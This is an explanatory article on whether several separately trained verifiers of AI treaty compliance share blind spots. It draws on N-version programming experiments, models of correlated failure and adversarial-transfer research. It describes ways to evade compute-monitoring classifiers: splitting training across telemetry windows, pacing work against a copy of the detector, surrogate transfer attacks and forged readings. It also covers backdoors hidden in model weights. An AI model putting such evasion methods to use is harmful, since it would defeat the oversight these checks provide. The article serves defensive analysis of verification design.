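# Do Separately Built Machine-Learning Verifiers Fail Together? The Evidence from Adversarial Transfer

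## Machine-learning verifiers and the argument for using several

An international agreement on artificial intelligence would set rules for how states and companies build and use AI systems. It might, for example, require developers to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them widely, or forbid training runs above a certain size. Verification means checking that the parties follow these rules. It matters most between rivals, because a state that holds back may end up at a disadvantage if another secretly continues.

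*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into four checks. A developer's account of what its chips did must be true, and the activity it describes must comply with the agreement. Known data centres must not be doing large amounts of undeclared work, and there must be no hidden data centres. The paper covers only activity on the scale of thousands of advanced chips running for months, because policing anything smaller would mean intruding on modest computer clusters and even consumer hardware.

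A verifier is a person or system that checks whether a party follows a rule. The evader is the party that tries to make a violation look compliant. Verifiers often have to examine more material than any team of inspectors could read, so a trained model is an obvious candidate for the work. A trained model is a program that has learned from examples how to tell one kind of thing from another.

### Where a trained model could do the checking

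Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier for workloads, the computations that chips run. It decides whether a graphics processing unit, the usual kind of AI chip, is training a model or doing something else, such as answering users' queries or mining cryptocurrency. Once a second, it collects nine readings the chip already produces, including power draw, temperature and memory in use. A random forest, which pools the votes of 400 decision trees learned from labelled runs, classifies the workload from patterns in those readings, without access to the developer's model, data or code.

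The second place is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Weights can hide a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a particular phrase, so a model that passed its safety tests might act differently for anyone who knows the phrase. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-year programme to find such backdoors, run by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. Some of the programme's detectors looked for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model, and one team's version learned which features to look for.

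Verifiers can also check training records, the developer's log of how it made a model. In a scheme called proof-of-learning, the developer saves intermediate copies of the model and the data used between them, and the verifier re-runs some stretches of training to see whether the results match the log. *SciCheck* (2026) adds a statistical "judge" model, which screens every submitted run before the re-running step and needs no saved copies. It is meant for scientists checking submitted runs rather than treaty inspectors, but the task is much the same.

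### How an evader fools a trained model

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. For example, someone might shift the pixels in a photograph of a stop sign by amounts too small to notice, chosen so that a model that classifies road signs labels it a speed limit sign. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can use them to calculate which way to push each pixel. A black-box attacker doesn't have the internals, but can train another model, called a surrogate, on similar photographs and attack that instead, hoping the altered picture also fools the target.

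In verification, an evasion input is any workload, file, record or set of weights shaped so that a detector passes it as compliant, and adversarial examples are one kind. Rahman and Tajdari made some against their own classifier. They could see its internals and knew that it relied partly on readings gathered over windows of five seconds or longer, so they considered placing four seconds of training across the boundary between two windows. Each window would then show training for less than half its length, and the classifier's verdict would lean towards whatever else was running. They also ran a copy of the classifier alongside the disguised workload. The workload trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training stayed below 0.30, and switched to other work when the estimate rose.

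An evader who could not steal the classifier might try the same trick with a surrogate model. Success would depend on transfer, which occurs when an input made to fool one model also fools another.

Treaty design partly determines how much the evader knows. Baker and colleagues point out that publishing the details of a verification mechanism lets every side test and trust it, but also helps a violator to spoof it. They suggest that the parties might vet some details in public and keep others confidential. Confidentiality turns a white-box problem into a black-box one, but it offers little protection if the evader can build a surrogate close enough to the real detector.

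### The case for redundancy

The usual remedy for a fallible check is to add another. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually use six "largely independent" approaches, each able to verify compliance on its own in its full form. The technical approaches all still need substantial research, and only those based on people are available at short notice.

| Approach | What it involves | Where a trained model could enter |
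|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps trustworthy records of the code and data it ran | Inspecting the declared data and code |
| Network taps | Separate devices log data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared workload | Analysing the logs, if an AI system takes the auditor's role |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power draw and similar signals, and trusted chips re-run parts of the declared work | Matching a workload to its power pattern; inspecting data and code |
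| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | None |
| Interviews of personnel | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Only through lie detection better than today's, which Baker and colleagues decline to recommend |
| National intelligence | States gather evidence through human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | None described |

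These approaches are "largely independent" because they rely on things as different as a chip, a cable, a power meter and an employee, rather than on six classifiers. For the technical approaches, Baker and colleagues consider three ways of running the tests: software with every step fixed in advance, human inspectors, and AI agents that design new tests as they go. Their detailed sketches assume the fixed software, in case neither of the others is available. They list simple workload classification from coarse measurements, such as power draw, only as a supplement, because it reveals too little to complete any of the four checks.

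The approaches overlap more than the table suggests, though. Using a trained model to inspect declared data and code is a single technique, and the paper relies on data and code inspection for three purposes: to back up the records kept by chips, to catch cheating when trusted chips re-run part of a workload, and to spot padded code that would distort the accounting of computing power. If the parties used the same kind of model for all three, a file that fooled it would weaken two of the six approaches at once.

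Rahman and Tajdari argue for redundancy on a smaller scale. If monitors watch the individual chip, the cluster and the whole facility, they say, an evader has to get past all of them at once, and the effort adds up. The evader does have to get past them all under an any-alarm rule, which treats a case as suspect if at least one verifier flags it. Evasion then requires a joint failure, meaning one input that fools every verifier whose alarm would have exposed it. But the effort adds up only if an evader who can defeat the first monitor must do more work to defeat the second.

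deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, come closer to the idea of several trained verifiers. They write about AI safety in general, with self-driving cars and chat assistants as examples and no treaty in view. Their starting point is a result from distributed computing about Byzantine faults, in which a component may fail in any way at all, including by sending false messages. To tolerate *f* such components, a system needs at least 3*f* + 1 of them and must require at least 2*f* + 1 to agree before it acts. With *f* = 1, that means four modules and a quorum of three. Any two groups of three drawn from four have at least two members in common, and at most one of those can be faulty. So at least one sound module belongs to both groups, and the system cannot settle on two contradictory answers.

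Four copies of one model would be a poor way to meet this condition, since they could all make the same mistake. deVadoss and Artzt therefore ask for modules that differ in algorithm, architecture, training data and hardware, ideally from a variety of vendors. They acknowledge that the guarantee is void if a single flaw can flip more than *f* modules, and the theorem does not show that failures are likely to stay within that limit. Their example is the Space Shuttle, where the four primary flight computers ran identical software and a fifth ran independently written software as a backup in case a bug disabled all four. Experiments are needed to show whether models from different vendors are more like the four primary computers or the fifth, and the paper reports none.

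The voting rule also affects how many models the evader must fool. If three votes out of four are enough to pass a workload as compliant, the evader needs to fool only three models, but under an any-alarm rule it must fool all four. The any-alarm rule causes more false alarms, because one faulty module can accuse an honest party. deVadoss and Artzt discuss this trade-off and mention two-out-of-three voting as a common compromise in safety engineering.

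### The argument against counting verifiers

One can grant that extra verifiers help when they fail separately and still doubt that trained models do. The objection runs:

1. The verifiers rely on trained models.
2. Inputs that fool one trained model often fool others trained separately.
3. An evader can find such inputs and realise them in a real workload, set of weights or training record.
4. Known ways of making models differ do not remove the shared weakness.

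Therefore the number of verifiers overstates the protection they provide.

On this argument, five detectors with a common weakness may still catch violations that one would miss, but they catch fewer than five independent detectors would. Each of its premises is open to challenge.

Verification may not need to rely on trained models. Half of Baker and colleagues' approaches depend on people, and fixed software could run the tests in the other half. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise proposes re-running parts of a training run in a data centre that both sides trust. According to the paper, this should verify practically every property of the run. Simple methods also exist for checking weights. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a check on adapters, which are small sets of weights that modify an existing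 model. The check compares one statistic with a published baseline and takes under a second on an ordinary processor for the adapter tested. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that an auditor can often read part of a trigger phrase from the weights without running the suspect model.

Avoiding trained detectors would not solve the problem, however, because fixed tests have blind spots too. *SciCheck* cites earlier work in which an adversary constructs logs that pass proof-of-learning with less work than honest training takes. Baker and colleagues describe a cruder trick, in which code that purports to train a model instead copies in finished weights hidden in the "training data". Several verifiers that re-run the same log in the same way could all miss this too.

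The premise that adversarial inputs often transfer between models needs a number in place of "often". It also covers only pairs of models. Under an any-alarm rule, an evader needs a single input that fools every verifier, which is at least as hard as fooling two and may be much harder.

An attacker must also be able to produce the input that would fool the verifiers. The pixels of a photograph can be changed almost at will, but a disguised training run still has to train a model. Rahman and Tajdari note that the step in which a model learns from its errors takes about twice the computation of the step in which it produces an output. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on the same amount of text. An evader can spread that energy over a longer period, which delays the training, or train less, which limits progress. However, an evader who owns the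 chips might forge the readings instead. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering, signs them on their way to the verifier and ensures that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

As for the last premise, deVadoss and Artzt treat building models with guaranteed differences in how they fail as an open research question. That is a reason not to assume that models from different vendors will catch one another's errors, but it is hardly evidence that no method can make them do so. Even a method that only reduced the overlap in their failures would make each added verifier more useful.

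## Independent construction and independent failure

Two verifiers can miss the same violation even if the teams that built them never communicated. The parties to an agreement can arrange independent construction by hiring different companies and keeping them apart, but this does not guarantee independent failure, which means that when one verifier misses a violation, the other is no more likely than usual to miss it too. Miss rates can be multiplied only if failures are independent. In that case, if two verifiers each miss 10% of violations, both will miss the same violation 1% of the time.

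Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs all of them on each input and takes the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

### The launch interceptor experiments

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Each program got a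 different set, because a common one might have filtered out mistakes the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and checked each program's 241 outputs against those of a reference program, counting any wrong output as a failure.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. The count of 1,255 is about 100 standard deviations more than independence would predict. The Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives the expected number as 127, so joint failures were roughly ten times as common as expected.

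Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Knight and Leveson blame neither mistake on the specification. About half the faults they found appeared in two or more programs, and programs from the two universities shared faults. When a questionnaire asked the students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, their answers were "surprisingly similar".

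The experiment used students and one small program, so it can't settle how often separately written software fails together. Proponents of N-version programming criticised it, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had described their work inaccurately. The original paper claims only that independence failed on this problem, and explicitly leaves open that N-version programming might work with more versions. Better development practice may also reduce coincident failures. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Cai and colleagues, in which trained programmers, a stable specification and a cleaner development process reduced them sharply.

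Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models equipped to write, run and correct programs, instead of human programmers. They gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems, which ran 23 models in total, and asked for a version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

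| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Written by | Students at two universities | Five coding agents |
| Languages | Pascal | Pascal, Python, Rust |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Most failures by one program, per million inputs | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | About 127 | About 115 |

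Using different languages did not prevent programs from failing together. In 146 cross-language pairs, each program failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs both failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the failures came from the specification's test for whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The test depends on the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many of the agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

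### Whether a dependent group is still worth having

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times. Within each of the three languages, at least two programs also failed together on exactly 419 inputs, so voting seems to have removed the isolated errors but not the shared one.

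Ron and colleagues take this as support for Hatton's 1997 argument. Hatton accepted that separately written programs fail together, but thought three ordinary versions with majority voting could still be more cost-effective than one excellent version. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) checked this against older data in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*. On the 1986 programs, an average trio under two-out-of-three voting failed about 19 times less often than an average single program, despite the shared mistakes.

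Their objection concerns whether the advantage of voting grows as the individual programs improve, as Hatton's case requires. They removed the worst of the 1986 programs one at a time to imitate a better development process. The advantage first shrank from 19-fold to 7-fold, then grew as high as 92-fold. But in a second experiment, with 20 programs, voting improved reliability only about twofold in the conditions where single programs failed least, and 64-fold in one where they failed far more often. So three mediocre detectors may or may not beat one good one, and anyone choosing between them would need to measure how much the detectors' failures overlap.

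### Why separate teams fail together

A year before the 1986 paper appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had worked out why independence should not be the default assumption. Imagine everybody who might have written the program. For each input *x*, the difficulty function θ(*x*) is the share of these people whose program would fail on *x*. Now pick two of the programs at random, separately. On a given input each fails with probability θ(*x*), and since the picks were separate, both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over inputs, in the proportions in which they come up in use, gives

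P(both fail) = E[θ²] = *p*² + Var(θ)

where *p* is the average failure rate, E[θ]. The last step is just the definition of variance, which is E[θ²] − *p*². Independence would give *p*² alone. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that comes up in use is equally difficult. For almost any real task, then, two separately built programs will fail together more often than independence predicts.

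In the derivation, the dependence arises even if the teams are perfectly isolated and share no code, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

Suppose that half of all possible verifiers would fail on each input in a hard tenth (θ = 0.5) and none would fail on the rest (θ = 0). The average failure rate *p* is then 0.05. If two verifiers failed independently, they would both fail with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. The actual probability is 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, which is ten times as high.

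The gap widens with each added verifier. In this example, each one halves the rate of joint failure, because the verifiers fail together only on hard inputs and each has an even chance of failing there. If their failures were independent, each added verifier would divide the rate by 20. Five verifiers would all fail on about 3 in 1,000 inputs, compared with about 3 in 10 million if their failures were independent.

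### When different methods help

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version comes from the same population. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, and let teams use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function. The same averaging, for one version built by method A and another by method B, gives

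P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = *p*_A *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative when inputs that are harder than average for method A tend to be easier than average for method B. The two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose each method fails half the time on a tenth of inputs, as before, but the two tenths don't overlap. Then the two versions never fail together.

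Two methods can have different difficulty functions and still fail together more often than independence predicts. If method A fails with probability 0.5 on the hard tenth of inputs, method B fails with probability 0.3 on the same tenth, and neither fails elsewhere, both fail on 1.5% of inputs, whereas independence predicts 0.15%. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the covariance between difficulty functions is probably not negative in practice, but Eckhardt and Lee's result is then the worst case.

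Almeida and colleagues applied both models to programs written by 14 language models for three programming problems. Pairing programs improved reliability, especially when the two came from different populations, but the size of the improvement depended on the problem, the programming language and the settings used to generate the code.

Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, applied the idea to trained image classifiers. Their claim that methods with different difficulty functions will produce negatively correlated failures is stronger than the model supports. More usefully, they trained 14 classifiers with a range of architectures, formed all 364 possible groups of three, and measured how much each group improved on its best member. They compared two kinds of diversity: how often the members gave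 different answers, and how much they differed in the pixels they relied on.

Rosales and colleagues found that, on ordinary photographs, groups of classifiers tended to gain more when their members relied on different pixels, but less when their members disagreed more often. A likely reason for the smaller gains is that frequent disagreement often means some members are worse. Choosing verifiers by how often they disagree could therefore produce a weaker group. The study also tested classifiers on images with added lines or water drops, but did not test deliberate attacks.

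### What changes when an evader chooses the input

All these probabilities are averages over random inputs, but an evader chooses which inputs to submit. In the example where a tenth of the inputs are hard, an evader who knows which ones are hard will submit only those. Each verifier then fails with probability 0.5, and both fail with probability 0.25. That is ten times the joint failure rate on random inputs, and a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

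Adding verifiers still helps here, since three would all fail with probability 0.125 and five would all fail with probability about 0.03. But it helps much less if the evader can find harder inputs. When θ is 0.95, five verifiers all fail with probability 0.77. An evader with copies of the actual verifiers can also try inputs until one gets past them all. If such an input exists and the evader can turn it into a working violation, the evader is certain to succeed.

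For the same reason, a negative covariance gives less protection than it appears to. Suppose the two methods with separate hard tenths also each fail with probability 0.9 on the same one input in a thousand. On random inputs they still fail together only 0.08% of the time, compared with 0.26% if their failures were independent. But an evader who submits only the rare input gets past both 81% of the time. The parties to an agreement should therefore care less about the average overlap than about the worst input an evader could realistically produce.

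Some evidence suggests that failures overlap more on unusual inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 language models write programs for 224 contest-style problems. On ordinary tests, the number of failures shared by the average pair of programs was 2.04 standard deviations above what independence predicts. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, it was 3.39 standard deviations above. Part of the increase is an artefact, because each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests and this measure grows with the number of tests. The edge cases were also not designed to defeat a particular program, as an evader's inputs would be.

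### Rules for combining verdicts

The any-alarm rule is harder to evade than a majority vote but causes more false alarms. The table shows how large both differences are for three hypothetical verifiers that each miss 10% of violations and wrongly flag 3% of honest workloads, assuming all their errors are independent.

| Rule | What the evader must do | Violations missed | Honest workloads flagged |
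|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier alone | Fool it | 10% | 3% |
| Any alarm | Fool all three | 0.1% | 8.7% |
| Majority vote | Fool two of the three | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Averaged scores | Bring the average below the threshold | Depends on the scores | Depends on the scores |

Under the any-alarm rule, an honest workload passes only if all three verifiers clear it, which happens with probability 0.97³, or 91.3%. The group would flag about 87 of every 1,000 honest workloads, while a single verifier would flag 30. To keep the group's false-alarm rate at 3%, the parties would have to tune each verifier to a rate of about 1%, which would usually make each one miss more violations.

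Dependence reduces false alarms. If the verifiers tend to flag the same honest workloads, the group's rate falls below 8.7%, and three identical verifiers would flag only 3% of them. But identical verifiers would also miss everything that one of them misses, so a low false-alarm rate under the any-alarm rule may mean the verifiers are too alike.

Running several malware detectors side by side has had encouraging results. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) describes a system by Oberheide and colleagues that sends suspicious files to several antivirus engines at once. The system detected 98% of 7,220 malware samples and did better than a single engine in 35% of cases. This test is closer to verification than a missile program is, because malware authors try to avoid detection. However, a collection of malware samples is an easier test than files made to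 get past that particular set of engines.

Majority voting keeps false alarms low but is a poor defence on hard inputs. Where θ is 0.5, a majority of three verifiers fails with probability 0.5, the same as one verifier. Where θ is 0.6, the majority fails with probability 0.648, which is worse than one verifier. Under the any-alarm rule, the failure probabilities are 0.125 and 0.216. Voting helps when most of the group is right, but an evader looks for inputs on which most are wrong.

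Nogueira and colleagues measured how much shared mistakes reduce the benefit of voting. Voting among three programs achieved only 0.43 of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and voting among five achieved 0.44. When all the programs came from the same model, the share fell below 0.3.

Averaging uses each verifier's confidence as well as its verdict. Suppose each verifier gives a probability that a workload is a violation, and the group flags anything whose average is above 0.5. Scores of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45 average 0.6, so one confident verifier can override two that are nearly undecided. But scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 average 0.43, so the workload passes, although the any-alarm rule would have flagged it. An evader who can't fool one verifier can therefore still pass by lowering the others' scores far enough.

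The groups that Rosales and colleagues tested generally did better with averaging than with voting. Under majority voting, the vast majority of the 364 groups were less accurate than their own best member. Two weaker classifiers can outvote a better one even when they are very unsure, and when three members give three different answers, the result is random. A verifier that only passes or flags a workload has two possible answers, so the comparison may not fully apply. The study also did not test the any-alarm rule.

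### The effective number of verifiers

The 0.1% in the table is correct only if the verifiers fail independently. Suppose instead that the first verifier misses 10% of violations, the second misses 60% of those, and the third misses 80% of what the first two both missed. The evader then gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 4.8%. That is 48 times the rate calculated under independence, though still less than half the first verifier's 10%.

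One way to express the loss is to ask how many independent verifiers would do equally well. If each misses a share *m* of violations, then *n* independent ones jointly miss *m*ⁿ. Setting this equal to the actual joint miss rate and solving for *n* gives the effective number of verifiers:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*m*)

Here the effective number is ln 0.048 / ln 0.1, or about 1.3, so three separately built verifiers would give an agreement only as much protection as about 1.3 independent ones. The second verifier raises the effective number from 1 to 1.2, and the third adds only about 0.1.

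The figures of 60% and 80% are invented, and measuring real ones can take a lot of testing. If three verifiers jointly missed 0.1% of violations, they would still have about a 5% chance of catching all of 3,000 violations drawn at random. A claim that the joint rate is below 0.1% would therefore need about 3,000 random violations with no joint misses to support it. For life-critical software, where the tolerable failure rate is far lower, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence. Verification may not need such extreme reliability, but a test on random violations would still be weak evidence about violations chosen by an evader.

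The effective number also has to be reported with the miss rate used to calculate it. In the example with a hard tenth, two verifiers facing random inputs have an effective number of 1.2. If an evader submits only hard inputs, each verifier misses half of them and the pair misses a quarter, as two independent verifiers with that miss rate would. The effective number rises to 2, even though the share of inputs that get past both verifiers rises from 2.5% to 25%.

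## Adversarial transfer between separately trained models

An evader who has fooled one verifier may or may not have fooled the next. Researchers measure how often the success carries over with a transfer rate, which Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, define in a form that also suits verification:

T(*s* → *t*) = (inputs in *C*ₜ that *t* misjudges after the attacker alters them to fool *s*) / (all inputs in *C*ₜ)

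Here *s* is the source model, *t* is the target, and *C*ₜ is the set of inputs that the target judged correctly before alteration. In verification, these inputs are the violations that the target would have caught.

Suppose a target catches 900 of 1,000 violations. An evader then alters all 1,000 to fool a surrogate, and the target now misses 270 of the 900, so the transfer rate is 30%. The rate excludes the other 100 because the target missed them without any attack, and counting them would make a poor detector look more vulnerable to transfer than it is. If the target still misses those 100, it misses 37% of all violations. The parties to an agreement need this figure too, because an evader gains from every miss.

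Each pair of verifiers has two transfer rates, one in each direction. Adversarial examples made against one model may often fool a second, even when the reverse is rare. The rate that matters depends on which verifier the evader can imitate.

### How a transfer attack works

The attacker starts with a surrogate model. The attacker can train one on similar data, use a public model, or, if they can query the target, train a model to reproduce its outputs.

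The next step is to alter an input until the surrogate gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who also proposed that models' largely linear behaviour explains transfer, introduced a quick way to do this, the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*)

*L* measures the surrogate's error on the original image *x*, and the gradient ∇ₓ*L* shows how slightly brightening each pixel would change that error. The method moves every pixel by the same amount, ε, up or down, whichever increases the error. Later attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient at each one.

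Finally, the attacker gives the target the altered input. In a pure transfer test, the attacker learns nothing from the target at any stage.

### The founding experiments

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were the first to examine transfer, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. To test whether the smallest change that fools a network is an accident of that network's training, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained three small networks. Networks A and B learned from the first half and network C from the second. A and C had the same layout, while B had larger layers.

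For each network, they searched for the smallest change to each test image that caused an error, then tested the other two networks on the altered images. They also repeated the test after enlarging each change from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Source → target | Errors with the smallest change | Errors with the enlarged change |
|---|---|---|
| A → B (same data, different layout) | 26.2% | 98% |
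| A → C (different data, same layout) | 5.9% | 43% |
| C → A (different data, same layout) | 8.2% | 27% |
| B → C (different data and layout) | 5.1% | 22% |
| Random noise → C | 2.4% | 2.7% |

These figures count every test image, but the networks misread only about 2% of the unaltered ones. With the smallest changes, the examples made against A fooled C only slightly more often than random noise did, so separate training data looks like good protection at that size. With the enlarged changes, they fooled C 43% of the time, while noise had almost no effect. The direction of change that caused errors in A evidently also caused errors in C, but C needed a larger change. Transfer also depended heavily on which network the examples were made against, at 43% from A to C and 27% from C to A, even though the two networks have the same layout.

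Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested whether transfer extends beyond neural networks. They used the same digits and compared five techniques:

- neural networks
- logistic regression, which scores each digit with a weighted sum of the pixels
- support vector machines, which place the boundary between classes so as to leave the widest gap
- decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests
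- nearest neighbours, which takes its answer from the most similar training images

They first used each technique to train five models, each on a separate set of 10,000 images. Examples transferred between logistic regression models more than 94% of the time, and between neural networks at least 49% of the time. The other three techniques were somewhat more resistant. The changes to the images were large, though. Attacks that used the fast gradient sign method set ε to 0.3, nearly a third of the brightness range.

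Papernot and colleagues then trained one model with each technique on all 50,000 training images and tested transfer between techniques. Depending on which model the altered images were made against, the decision tree misclassified between 47% and 89% of them, and the neural network between 0.8% and 38%. The support vector machine misclassified 91% of the images made against logistic regression. A sixth model, which output the most common answer of the other five, misclassified up to 44%. The rates for images made against the decision tree aren't comparable with the rest, because the attack on the tree made changes about a tenth as large.

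Choosing a different technique therefore did not reliably prevent transfer. The decision tree result suggests that Rahman and Tajdari's workload classifier, which pools 400 such trees, may also be vulnerable, although Papernot and colleagues did not test a forest.

They also attacked models that Amazon and Google had trained for them through commercial services. They had the target model label 100 images, trained a surrogate on those labels, and used the surrogate to generate altered copies for the target to label. Each round doubled the collection, so three rounds brought the total to 800 queries. Examples made with a logistic regression surrogate fooled Amazon's model 96% of the time and Google's 89%. Amazon's model already misread about 8% of unaltered digits, so the attack did not cause all of its errors. Amazon's model also turned out to use logistic regression, as the surrogate did.

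### Any error or a chosen one

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested transfer on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, rather than on digits, which have only ten. They used five public networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, so earlier mistakes could not inflate the results.

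Between 61% and 95% of the examples made against one network fooled another when any wrong label counted as success. The rate was only 0% to 4% when the second network had to give a particular wrong label.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues plotted slices through the space of possible images around a photograph. The networks gave the correct label only in a central area of each slice, and the edges of that area nearly coincided across all five networks. Outside it, the arrangement of wrong labels differed from network to network. An attacker who wants any error only has to move the image out of the central area, and a change that does this for one network will often do it for another. But an attacker who wants a pug labelled "sea lion" has to move the image into the "sea lion" region, which may be somewhere else for the second network. That region may not be in the slice at all, since no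 slice contained more than 21 of the 1,000 labels.

Using several surrogates at once helped with both aims. Liu and colleagues made examples against four of the networks and tested them on the fifth. Examples made to produce a chosen label did so 11% to 46% of the time. Those made to cause any error succeeded 94% to 100% of the time, even with smaller changes than before.

A verifier that classifies workloads only as compliant or non-compliant can misclassify a violation only as compliant. This is the error the evader wants, so the difficulty of transferring a chosen label between models offers little protection.

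Transfer rates between such verifiers may be lower than 61% to 95%. With 1,000 labels, an attack succeeds if the network mistakes one breed of dog for a similar breed, whereas an attack on a verifier with only two categories has to make it classify a violation as a non-violation. Deepfake detectors also give one of two verdicts, and Mamede and colleagues found average transfer rates of only 7% with one attack and 20% with another, though they allowed much smaller changes than Liu and colleagues did.

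### Where measurement stands in 2026

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and compared them under common conditions. For most tests, they altered 1,000 photographs to fool one source network, ResNet-50, changing each pixel by at most 16 on the 0–255 brightness scale. The targets included seven other undefended networks and five defences. The table shows how often four of the attacks fooled the source and three of the undefended targets.

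| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| The same method in ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| OPS, which adds random transformations and perturbations to the search | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |

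Taking ten steps instead of one makes the attack much better against the source but worse against the other networks, because the changes become too specific to the source. Newer attacks try to avoid this. ViT is a transformer, a different kind of network from ResNet-50. With the same source and the same limit on changes, the success rate against ViT ranges from 7.5% to 90.6% depending on the attack. A low transfer rate between two verifiers may therefore mean only that the testers used a weak attack.

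Attacks that aim for a chosen label also transfer far more often now. With a single source network, the best attack in the benchmark made the seven other undefended networks give the chosen label between 42% and 94% of the time, but it succeeded less than 3% of the time against four of the five defences.

The benchmark calculates success rates over all altered images, including any that the target would have misjudged anyway, which probably distorts some results. Gradient-based attacks succeeded between 7.5% and 68.4% of the time against ViT, but the same attacks all succeeded between 39.7% and 49.7% of the time against a network defended by training on adversarial examples. The most likely explanation is that this network already misread more than a third of the unaltered photographs, in which case most of its apparent vulnerability is ordinary error.

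Test settings have long made results hard to compare. Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, were already describing problems with how researchers assessed transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues identify several that persist:

- Two papers can use the same network design with different weights. A widely used software library now supplies ResNet weights that are harder to fool than its older ones.
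- Some researchers test altered images as exact decimal numbers. A real attacker usually has to save a file, which rounds each pixel to a whole brightness level and may undo part of the change.
- Some attacks calculate gradients for many copies of an image at every step, so they use far more computation than the attacks they are compared with.
- Researchers often leave strong older attacks out of their comparisons. Several newer gradient-based attacks did worse in the benchmark than one that preceded them.

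### What a transfer rate leaves out

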